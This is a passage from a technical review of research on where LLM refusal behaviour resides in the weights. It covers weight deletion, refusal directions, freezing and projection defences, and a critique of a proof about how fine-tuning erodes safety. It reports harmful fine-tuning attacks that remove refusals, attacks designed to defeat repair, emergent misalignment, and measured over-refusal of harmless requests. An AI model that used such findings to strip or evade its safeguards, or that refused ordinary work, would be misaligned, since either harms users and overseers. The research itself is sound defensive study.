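Orgad and colleagues tested harmless requests close to topics that models learn to refuse, where they most expected damage. They wrote ordinary questions about personal finance, a subject where some requests, such as those about insider trading, are harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but apologised first in 73% and 46% of cases. Refusing most harmless questions about personal finance is a large loss of utility, and TriviaQA would not detect it.

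Deletion also impaired the models' understanding of harm more than "largely intact" suggests. The Llama model wrongly judged harmless requests to be harmful 32% of the time, up from 2% before deletion. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the average quality of explanations of why requests were harmful fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. Both measurements bypassed refusals, so more frequent refusal can't explain these changes. The ability to write harmful content still fell much further than either of these abilities, whereas deleting refusal weights raised the Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.55 to between 0.73 and 0.78. Harmful writing and refusal can therefore each be reduced without reducing the other, but recognising harm is less cleanly separate from writing harmful content.

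### Necessary weights, and what later training restores

Orgad and colleagues state that they have shown that the selected weights are necessary for writing harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Setting all other weights to zero leaves a model that cannot function, because writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, knowledge and reasoning.

Weights that are necessary for a behaviour may become unnecessary after further training. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful writing, so the knowledge behind it had survived. However, a judge assessing practical usefulness scored the restored answers lower than those of an intact model given the same training, and some were laid out like harmful instructions but contained nothing usable.

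Harmless fine-tuning had less effect. After training on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the intact Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.300, compared with 0.036 for the model with deleted weights. The benefit was much smaller in the larger Qwen model, which scored 0.224 intact and 0.153 with weights deleted.

Orgad and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, may recommend stealing when someone asks about a marriage. The researchers used 6,000 examples each of bad advice on medicine, extreme sports and finance. For each topic, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples, used its answers to the other 1,000 prompts to choose weights, and deleted those weights from the original model before fine-tuning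 it.

The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but it spread much less to other subjects. Deleting weights chosen with one kind of advice often helped against another kind, but deleting random weights did not. Deleting the weights for harmful writing helped only occasionally, so the two problems seem to have largely different causes. Some deletions had side effects, including a significant loss of coding ability in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model when the weights were chosen with the sports advice.

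### How both results can be right

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Ponkshe and colleagues used models with between 1 and 7 billion weights, and Orgad and colleagues also found no separation at the size of the smallest Qwen model in that study. But size can't explain all of it, because safety separated well from capability in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which is barely larger than the biggest models Ponkshe and colleagues used.

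The two groups also use "utility" differently: Orgad and colleagues mean abilities that the model already has and should keep, while Ponkshe and colleagues mean the mathematics that a model gains from fine-tuning. General knowledge hardly changed in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy on the broad knowledge test MMLU stayed at 61–62% in one Qwen model and 64–65% in another, whatever they projected. They showed that filtering an update removes the useful things a model learned from it along with the harmful ones. That result is compatible with removing a finished model's ability to write harmful text without disturbing what it knows.

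The units also differ, which can affect whether a separation is found. Suppose part of a model computes one output number, $y = w_1h + w_2m$, where $h$ is 1 for harmful requests and $m$ is 1 for mathematics problems. Harmful training changes $w_1$ and mathematics training changes $w_2$. Because there is only one output direction, the two updates overlap completely, and a projection either keeps both or removes both. But undoing only the change to $w_1$ would remove the harm and leave the mathematics untouched. Ponkshe and colleagues projected on the output side of each matrix, so their test could not have detected this kind of separation.

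Conversely, a few weights can involve many directions. If the 80,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were spread evenly over its 224 layer matrices, each matrix would have about 360. If no two of these were in the same row or column, deleting them would change the matrix along about 360 independent directions. Singular value decomposition also ranks directions by how far training moved the weights, not by how much the movement affected behaviour. Suppose an update moves one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1. The first accounts for 99.99% of the update's squared length, but if refusal depends on the second, the top direction misses it. Ponkshe and colleagues list their restriction to linear subspaces as a limitation.

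The distinction between refusing and writing harmful content explains less than it might seem to. The harm score in the projection experiments rises when a model stops refusing, whether or not it has become better at writing harmful content, so these experiments mostly concern refusal. But refusal can be separated from general knowledge by deletion. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways, and factual accuracy fell only slightly each time, although one method deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. The two sets of deleted weights overlapped by 0.02%, which is further evidence that a separable behaviour need not have a unique location.

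The remaining difference is that deletion is applied to a finished model, while projection tests whether one can sort the changes that later training makes. Those changes need not involve the weights that deletion picks out. The experiment on emergent misalignment is the best evidence connecting the two, because deleting weights before fine-tuning altered what the fine-tuning did. However, it studied a behaviour other than refusal, and it relied on individual weights identified through a trial run of the same or similar training.

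The positive result is harder to explain away, because a steep trade-off curve shows that some separation is possible, while a failed search may have missed it. Li and colleagues conclude from the projection results and their own that safety is unlikely to lie in separable subspaces or in regions that searches can consistently identify. The evidence supports this conclusion for subspaces made from the largest changes in alignment training, but not for small sets of individual weights in larger aligned models, at least where the behaviour is writing harmful content and general capability is measured by scores on general tests.

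### Refusal as a direction in activations

A separate line of research studies how refusal is represented in the vectors that a model computes as it reads a request. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews the main results. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in aligned models: suppressing it stops refusals of harmful requests, and adding it causes refusals of harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues replied in 2025 that there are cones of such directions, meaning that many mixtures of a few basic directions have the same effect. As described earlier, a direction for harmfulness is distinct from the one for refusal.

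*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and for vague requests. Each kind has its own direction in the model's internal vectors, and the directions for safety refusals lie closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of the directions gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. To explain this, the study breaks the vectors into simpler components and finds a core shared by all the refusals, plus components specific to each kind that affect the style of the refusal. Suppressing one direction still leaves other refusal components in place.

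It is tempting to conclude that a single direction must correspond to a small set of weights. But the strength of the signal along a direction $r$ is a sum over everything that the layers have added to the vector:

$$r^\top x = r^\top x_0 + \sum_{\ell} r^\top\bigl(a_\ell + m_\ell\bigr),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP in layer $\ell$. Three layers that contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 produce the same total as one layer that contributes 1. Intervening on the direction has the same effect on later layers in both cases, but the weights responsible are different.

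In Llama-3-8B, the candidates include about 2.4 billion weights in the matrices that write directly into this vector. A typical direction has a component along each of the vector's 4,096 coordinates, so changing almost any of those weights can change the signal slightly. The weights that compute the inputs to these matrices also affect it, as do those that later turn the signal into words.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works. They describe it as local control, meaning that behaviour in a particular model is very sensitive to movement along certain directions at certain layers. They dispute a further assumption behind some defences, that these directions form a subspace that is specific to safety and stays fixed as the weights change. Finding a direction in the aligned model can't establish this, because fine-tuning may change how much the layers add along that direction or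 how later layers respond to it.

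## Whether protecting a region preserves safety during fine-tuning

If refusals depend on particular weights, a model should still refuse after a developer freezes those weights and fine-tunes the others. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of region, and their results range from almost no protection to almost complete protection.

A deletion experiment changes the weights in a region $R$ and holds the others fixed. Freezing does the opposite, and it preserves safety only if

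$$S(\theta + \Delta) \ge S(\theta) - \delta$$

for every update $\Delta$ that training might produce without changing $R$, where $\delta$ is the loss of safety that the developer will tolerate. Ending refusals by deleting $R$ does not imply this without a further premise, that no change to the other weights can override $R$.

### Two frozen weights and a free one

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 > 0.5$, and safety training has left $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_3 = 0$. SNIP gives $w_3$ a score of zero, so a search returns $w_1$ and $w_2$ as the safety region. Deleting both ends the refusals, which seems to confirm the result. But if we instead freeze $w_1$ and $w_2$ and fine-tune the model, training could push $w_3$ to −2. The sum would then be 0, and the model would stop refusing even though $w_1$ and $w_2$ had not changed.

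Freezing weights slows the loss of refusals. Suppose each training step lowers every trainable weight by 0.1. With nothing frozen, the sum falls by 0.3 per step and refusals end after 5 steps. With $w_1$ and $w_2$ frozen, it falls by 0.1 per step and refusals last until step 15. Whether freezing appears to work therefore depends on when the experiment stops, since only the model with frozen weights still refuses after 10 steps and neither refuses after 20.

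### Freezing during ordinary fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on small samples of Alpaca while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety. After 100 examples, the model answered 94% of harmful prompts with nothing frozen, 94% with 48% of the weights frozen and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing made more difference after only 10 examples, when the corresponding rates were 53%, 34% and 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

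Li and Kim used the same model and dataset but were more optimistic about freezing. They froze whole units and trained the frozen models for twice as many passes, so that they fitted the new data at least as well as the unfrozen model. With nothing frozen, fine-tuning raised the harmful rate on HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4, from 0.3% to 16.1%. The rate rose to 7.2% when they froze about 7.5% of the units, and to 4.5% when they froze about 72% of the model, made up of all the units that serve safety, including those that also serve utility.

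However, fine-tuning damaged the safety of the two unfrozen models to very different degrees. On AdvBench prompts, with refusals identified by stock phrases, Wei and colleagues' model answered 94% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, while Li and Kim's answered 5.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The two studies used different subsets of the prompts, but most of the gap probably comes from the training settings. Li and Kim therefore tested freezing against much milder damage, the same condition in which Wei and colleagues found that freezing helped.

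Protection was weaker in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To save computation, Li and Kim also froze its first 12 layers, which include nearly all the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues identified in that model. Even with these layers and all the safety-serving units frozen, the harmful rate rose from 3% to 23.6% after training on the instruction dataset Dolly. It reached 37.2% when the units were not frozen.

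### Training only the least sensitive weights

Qi, Wu and colleagues developed a method called Safety Preserving Adaptation, which trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores and freezes the rest. They tested it on three chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The new tasks were news classification, medical questions and school mathematics, with 1,000 training steps each.

Training only the selected 10% of the weights raised the success rate of harmful requests by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 points on WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests. The published summary that safety fell by no more than 1% therefore fits only HarmBench, and only roughly. Training a random 10% instead raised the rate by about 9 to 11 points on HarmBench and 15 to 18 points on WildJailbreak, while the models learned the tasks about equally well. Both versions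 trained the same number of weights, so the difference must come from which weights were trained.

The scoring was lenient, because only the top grade on a five-point scale counted as harmful. A reply with explicitly prohibited content that fell short of full compliance would get a 4 and pass. The experiment shows that harmless training can change a particular tenth of the weights with little effect on refusals, but not that safety is confined to a small part of the model. None of the training data rewarded harmful answers, so the experiment didn't test whether training that did could change those weights enough to override the frozen ones.

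Zhao, Zhang and colleagues strengthen safety neurons before fine-tuning instead of freezing them. They train the model on refusals, changing only the safety neurons that it does not also need for general text, and then fine-tune it normally. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score of 26 with this preparation and 41 without it. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 36 and rose to 41 with the preparation and 79 without it. They attribute the remaining loss of safety to a shortage of safety neurons that serve no other purpose.

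Qi, Wu and colleagues included this method in their comparison and found it only slightly better than choosing weights at random. But they chose its neurons as the weights to train on the new task, instead of strengthening them first.

### Freezing when the data is harmful

The hardest test of a frozen region is to have an attacker who knows what is frozen train the model on harmful answers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

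They first fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples with nothing frozen, which ended nearly all refusals. To find where refusal could be restored, they ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced the fine-tuned model's internal vectors for every token at one layer with the original's. Replacing the vectors in early layers had little effect, but at a certain depth refusals returned abruptly.

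They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this meant freezing 18 of the 32 layers. After training, the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, down from 92–96% originally. The other five models also had refusal rates below 5% after training.

Lee and colleagues also froze the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had reported in four models. Refusal rates still fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%, and freezing the same number of other layers did not give clearly worse results. Li, Yao and colleagues had found that freezing the safety layers largely preserved refusals, but they had tested this on ordinary instructions and on data with hidden triggers.

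Lee and colleagues repeated the side-by-side comparison after the freeze and found the new damage in later layers. In one set of Llama runs, restoring the vectors at layer 15 had brought refusals back without the freeze. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, restoring them at layers 18, 21 or 24 no longer helped, and refusals returned only at layer 27 or 28. The late layers had also changed in the unfrozen run, but not enough to stop refusals on their own. When only the late layers could change, training altered them more and they overrode the rest, much like $w_3$ in the toy model.

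However, counting refusals misses part of the effect. Llama Guard rated 89–95% of OLMo-2-13B's replies as unsafe after unrestricted training, but only 23–63% when the early layers were frozen. Freezing the same number of final layers instead gave 89–96%. Across the six models, freezing the early layers raised the share of replies that did not refuse but were still rated safe from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these replies included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the early layers seems to have preserved some caution even though the models had stopped refusing.

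Freezing also worked better with fewer harmful examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it preserved refusals after training on 10 harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of 100 examples were harmful and the rest taught an ordinary task, the model learned the task and still refused 74–92% of harmful requests. When 15% were harmful, it refused only 8–14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but can't stop someone who chooses how many to include.

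### Whether the studies conflict

| Study | Training data | Main safety test | Effect of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 10–100 ordinary instructions | absence of refusal phrases | helps at 10 examples, barely at 100 |
| Li and Kim, Llama 2 | Alpaca or Dolly | GPT-4 | prevents 44–73% of the rise in harm |
| Li and Kim, Llama 3 | Alpaca or Dolly | GPT-4 | prevents 18–40% of the rise |
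| Qi, Wu and colleagues | 1,000 steps on a harmless task | top grade from GPT-4o | prevents nearly all of the rise |
| Lee and colleagues | 5–100 harmful examples | coherent refusals | helps at low doses, fails at 100 |

These results are mostly compatible. Freezing protects refusals when training puts little pressure on them, and the protection fades as the pressure grows. The sensitivity of the remaining trainable weights also matters. Wei and colleagues left 33% of the weights free, while Qi, Wu and colleagues left only 10%, chosen for their low scores. This partly explains why 1,000 steps did less damage in the second study than 100 examples did in the first.

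Defences can still be compared only roughly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes over a harmless dataset and then fell, so a defence's apparent benefit can depend on when training stops. In both of their 8-billion-parameter models, harmfulness ended close to its starting level even with no defence. They also note that two widely cited defences, Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, were tested on different layers, with different training settings, harmful questions and judges.

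### What alignment training changes

Other weights may be able to override a frozen region because alignment training seems to leave the abilities behind harmful answers in place. Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how preference tuning made a GPT-2 model less toxic. The MLP weights that promote toxic words barely changed. Small changes across many layers shifted the model's internal vectors so that they activated those weights less, and the researchers could reverse the effect. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) similarly found, in small models with artificial tasks, that fine-tuning that seemed to remove an ability usually left it in place under a thin "wrapper". A little further training brought the ability back.

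Neither study examined refusals in chat models, but evidence from chat models supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three base models and their aligned versions to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.94 on the base models and 0.95–0.98 on the aligned ones. The base models therefore already had much of the information needed to recognise harmful requests, which suggests that alignment mainly taught them to act on it.

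Li and Kim describe a larger change. By their count, about 69% of the units in Llama-2-7B served only utility before alignment and gained a safety role from it. But because the base model had no safety training, they sorted its units only as useful or redundant. A unit could therefore be newly counted as serving safety after alignment even if its weights had hardly changed.

Training a small fraction of a model's weights can be enough to make it refuse harmful requests. Qi, Wu and colleagues trained only the top 1% of weights by ESI score in the base version of Llama-3-8B, for 100 steps on examples of refusals. The success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 5.2%, close to the 4.0% from training every weight. Training a random 1% reduced it only to 32.7%. If changing 1% of the weights can connect recognition of harmful requests to refusal, a comparably small change elsewhere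 might disconnect them.

### Freezing combinations of weights

In the three-weight model, a developer could protect refusals by freezing the sum $w_1 + w_2 + w_3$ instead of any single weight. Training could still raise $w_1$ by 1 and $w_2$ by 2 if it lowered $w_3$ by 3. Two of the three degrees of freedom would remain available for new tasks, and no change that kept the sum fixed could end the refusals.

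Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply a related idea to full matrices. They record the input vectors that reach a matrix $W$ as the model processes harmful prompts with refusals, and collect them as the columns of $H$. They then decompose

$$HH^\top = U\Sigma U^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the inputs lies along each. The rewritten matrix $\tilde W = WU$ produces the same outputs when its inputs are expressed in these directions. Each of its entries now multiplies a combination of input numbers instead of a single one. They freeze the entries with the largest gradients on refusals and train the others.

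A safety-tuned Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on a new task and then scored for harmfulness, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of adversarial prompt. The score was 53.8 with nothing frozen during fine-tuning, 34.0 with 10% of the original weights frozen and 18.4 with 50% frozen. When the weights were rewritten in different coordinates, freezing only 10% of the entries reduced the score to 14.7. Earlier sections argued that the importance of individual weights depends on the choice of coordinates, and here that choice had a large effect on how well freezing preserved safety.

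The guarantee is weaker than in the toy model, though. Freezing an entry of $\tilde W$ fixes how the matrix responds to one direction of its input. Earlier layers can still change that input, and later layers can come to use the output differently, as they did in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A developer can also leave training unrestricted and repair the model afterwards. Yi and colleagues do this with the exaggerated safety model described earlier. They compare its selected LoRA weights with the same weights in the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. They are more likely to overwrite the fine-tuned values with the safety model's in the layers where the two differ most.

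They tested this on Llama-3-8B models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with 1% to 30% harmful examples in the data. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 61.1% to 22.8%, and accuracy on the task stayed at about 95%. The benefit depended on the model's original safety training. With 5% harmful data, repair reduced unsafe answers from 55.1% to 17.0% when that training used one kind of preference tuning, but only from 53.3% to 46.6% when it used supervised fine-tuning.

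The repair copies weights from a model with stronger safety training than the original, so it may add safety as well as restore it. Its success therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged only the weights that the repair replaced.

Lee and colleagues tried a repair that doesn't require identifying a safety region. They applied singular value decomposition to the fine-tuning update and removed the two largest directions from each matrix. In four models that were fine-tuned briefly and only on their attention weights, this restored refusal rates to 76–100%, while removing two random directions never raised them above 26%. Removing the random directions also removed less of the update, so the comparison can't separate the effect of which directions were removed from the effect of how much was removed.

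The repair worked less well after other kinds of training. After longer training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the repair recovered only 35% of the original refusal rate, and an attack designed to spread the update over more directions defeated it completely. One version of the repair brought the refusal rate to 98% but also made the model refuse 66% of harmless test requests.

### Projecting the update

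Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the LoRA update itself. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe it, the method takes alignment directions from the difference between the aligned and base models' weights and treats them as a safety subspace. If an update is not similar enough to its projection onto that subspace, the method replaces the update with the projection. It needs no further training or safety data.

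Projecting fine-tuning updates onto the alignment subspace assumes that updates along the alignment directions are safe and that a model can learn a new task within them. The first assumption can fail because projection keeps updates that reverse alignment as well as those that strengthen it. Suppose alignment moved two weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, so that only changes to the second weight lie in the subspace. Fine-tuning then adds $(3, -2)$, where the 3 teaches the task and the −2 undoes the alignment. Projection removes the 3 and keeps the −2, which returns the model to its unaligned weights without teaching it the task.

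Harmful training does not have to reverse alignment so exactly. But in projection experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues, projecting onto the alignment directions preserved more of the harm than projecting onto random ones, which suggests that the problem is real.

Safe LoRA gave only modest protection when Yi and colleagues compared it with their own method. On the sentiment task, Safe LoRA lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 61.1% to 53.1%. On GSM8K with 5% harmful data, it lowered the share from 53.2% to 45.0%, but accuracy fell from 51.0% to 27.2%.

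Lee and colleagues compared a similar projection with shrinking the update to the same size. Projection restored refusals better after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so the alignment directions carry some useful information. Against two attacks designed to evade repair, projection did no better than shrinking.

Other methods remove the part of each training update that lies along parameter directions where changes strongly affect safety. However, the curvature of the training objective can still cause the parameters to move in those directions as training continues.

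## Mathematical accounts of how fine-tuning erodes safety

Freezing and projection experiments measure how much safety a defence preserves, but they don't explain why harmless training weakens refusals. The most detailed mathematical explanation so far, by Springer and colleagues, derives the decline in safety from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and of a safety measure. Other groups have proved upper limits on how much safety fine-tuning can remove, or have mapped how refusals vary as the weights change. Most of these accounts concern how fast a model loses safety, and few identify the weights responsible.

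### Safety loss near the aligned model

Take a set of harmful requests $x$ with ideal answers $y$, such as refusals. Springer and colleagues define the safety loss $\ell$ as the fall in the average log-probability of these answers, compared with the aligned weights $\theta^*$:

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

They assume that the aligned model is already optimal, meaning that it gives every answer exactly its ideal probability. Any change in its predictions then raises $\ell$, so $\ell$ has its minimum of zero at $\theta^*$ and no slope there. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, this leaves

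$$\ell(\theta^*+\delta) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta + O(\lVert\delta\rVert^3),$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix and the last term is an error that shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the size of the change.

If a model had two weights and $F$ had 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, moving only the first weight by 0.1 would make the quadratic term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$ equal 0.5, where $\delta$ is the change in the weights. Moving only the second by 0.1 would make it 0.00005. In a larger model, the eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. The sensitive subspace is spanned by the $d$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. Each direction generally involves many weights, so the subspace does not correspond to a particular set of safety weights. Rescaling the coordinates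 can also change the subspace.

The share of a random update's squared length that falls in this subspace is the $d/n$ given earlier, or about 0.000000014 for 100 directions in a model with 7 billion weights. A step of length 1 along a direction with curvature 1,000 would cause a safety loss of 500. A random step of the same length would cause a loss of about 0.000007 on average, even if all 100 directions had that curvature.

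### The Alignment Instability Condition

Real fine-tuning follows the gradient of a particular training loss, so its direction is not random. Let $g$ be that gradient at $\theta^*$, $H$ the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives, and $P$ the projection onto the sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
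2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first step almost misses the sensitive subspace: $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The path bends towards the subspace: $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert \ge \gamma$, where $F^{1/2}$ weights each direction by the square root of its curvature.

Springer and colleagues treat training as gradient flow, a continuous version of gradient descent in which the weights always move at velocity $-g$. As the weights move, the gradient changes, and the resulting acceleration is $Hg$. After a short time $t$,

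$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

The second condition keeps most of the first term out of the sensitive subspace, and the third condition puts part of the second term inside it. The distance moved within the subspace therefore grows as $t^2$. Safety loss is quadratic in that distance, so it grows as $t^4$.

Two weights, $x$ and $y$, are enough to see this happen. Let the training loss be $-x + cxy$ and the safety loss $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, and start at $x=y=0$. Training rewards a larger $x$ and at first leaves $y$ alone. But as $x$ grows, the term $cxy$ makes it worthwhile to lower $y$. Gradient flow gives

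$$\dot x = 1 - cy, \qquad \dot y = -cx,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. At small $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ about $-ct^2/2$, so the safety loss is about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$. Training for twice as long multiplies it by 16.

The safety loss grows slowly at first. If training had pushed directly on $y$ at rate 1, the loss would have been $\lambda t^2/2$. With $\lambda = 100$ and $c = 1$, that is 0.5 at $t = 0.1$, compared with 0.00125 for the curved path. Springer and colleagues present the fourth-power law as an explanation for sudden safety failures. It explains why a failure might follow a period of little safety loss, but the failure would come no earlier than it would with direct overlap.

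### Checking the proof

The published corollary states that the three conditions imply a safety loss of at least order $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$ for all sufficiently small $t$. The derivation has several problems, and the paper's appendices resolve only some of them.

The most serious problem concerns the error term. Most of the movement lies outside the sensitive subspace and grows in proportion to $t$, so an error of order $\lVert\delta\rVert^3$ can be of order $t^3$. At small $t$, an error of that size exceeds the $t^4$ term and makes the lower bound negative, and therefore uninformative. The appendix keeps the $t^3$ error until its last line, then drops it without justification.

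Part of this can be repaired if the first step has no effect on safety, so that $Fg = 0$. Gradient flow can run backwards from $\theta^*$ as well as forwards, and because the starting model is optimal, $\ell$ is never negative on either side. A $t^3$ term would change sign with $t$ and make $\ell$ negative on one side, so it must be zero. The loss then starts at $t^4$ or a higher even power.

But the $t^4$ term can vanish as well. Keep the same training loss and change the safety loss to

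$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(y + \tfrac{c}{2}x^2\right)^2.$$

At the starting point, this function has the same Fisher matrix as before, and the initial gradient and the coupling $\gamma = c\sqrt\lambda$ are also unchanged, so all three conditions hold. Yet the bracket stays close to zero, because $y$ falls by $ct^2/2$ while $cx^2/2$ rises by the same amount. What remains is about $c^3t^4/8$, and squaring it gives a safety loss of $\lambda c^6t^8/128$. With $\lambda = 100$ and $c = 1$:

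| $t$ | Safety loss $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$ | Safety loss $\tfrac12\lambda(y+cx^2/2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.000000008 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.0005 |

In the second case, the points of equal safety form a curved valley, and the training path bends along with it. The third condition measures how far the path bends, but safety depends on how far it bends away from the valley. An exact match between the two curves would be a coincidence in a real model, so growth as $t^4$ is still normal when the first step has no component in the sensitive directions. But the three conditions do not make that growth inevitable, as the paper claims they do.

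The first step may also overlap slightly with the sensitive subspace. The appendix's full bound on the drift is

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon\, t - C t^3,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$ and $C$ is a constant. The main text leaves out the factor $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$. The quadratic term has to outgrow the linear one before the bound is useful, which takes until $t = 2\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}/\gamma$, and by then the cubic term must still be small. The proof of the corollary acknowledges the first requirement, but the corollary itself covers all times from zero. Adding $-0.1y$ to the training loss of the two-weight example, with $c=1$, shows why this matters. Then $y$ is about $0.1t - t^2/2$, so the safety loss rises, returns to zero at about $t = 0.2$ and only afterwards grows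 steadily.

The factor $\lambda$ does appear twice. The coupling $\gamma$ already includes $F^{1/2}$, so in the two-weight example $\gamma^2$ is $\lambda c^2$ and the loss is $\gamma^2t^4/8$, with no further $\lambda$. The appendix proof correctly ends with $\gamma^2t^4$. The extra factor probably comes from the paper's informal introduction, where $\gamma$ measures plain distance.

Finally, the sensitive subspace can rotate as the weights change. According to the main text, this rotation adds only constant factors and lower-order corrections. Appendix B, however, subtracts $\rho t^2$ from the drift, where $\rho$ depends on how fast the subspace rotates. This term is of the same order as the main term, so the bound fails if $\rho$ is large enough. The paper's stated condition is $\gamma > \rho$, but its own inequality requires $\gamma > 2\rho$.

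### Starting from a perfect model

The proof requires the aligned model to be optimal because otherwise $\ell$ has a slope at $\theta^*$, and for small changes in the weights, a slope affects $\ell$ more than curvature does. In the first two-weight example, if safety were best at $y = -0.02$ instead of 0, training would improve safety at first because it lowers $y$, and safety would not fall below its starting level until $t = 0.28$. If safety were best at $y = +0.02$, the safety loss would grow as $t^2$ from the beginning.

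Springer and colleagues describe the assumption as idealised and stronger than necessary. In Appendix C, they instead assume that $\ell$ is at least $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ minus a cubic error. That inequality is essentially their first theorem, so the appendix shows what the later steps require but gives no reason to think a real aligned model satisfies it.

### The evidence for the condition

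Springer and colleagues tested for low-rank sensitivity by computing gradients on 100 safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset, compressing them with a random projection and forming a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues of these matrices fell off sharply in every layer. Part of this drop would occur in any model, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The evidence for low-rank sensitivity therefore comes from how unequal the non-zero eigenvalues are.

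They also prove that the Fisher matrix has low rank if the error signals that reach a weight matrix during training lie in a few directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and ten error-signal directions, the theorem allows up to 40,960 sensitive directions, which is 0.24% of the total but far more than the hundred or so that make the random-update argument striking.

Their second test used an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the compressed weight change after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5 (most harmful).

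| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum (summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected as risky | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
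| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

According to the paper, all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama model's score fell slightly, from 1.11 to 1.10, after LoRA training on either SAMSum or GSM8K. The categories also do not always predict which data does more damage. In the Qwen model with LoRA, ordinary school mathematics did more than the Alpaca examples selected as risky.

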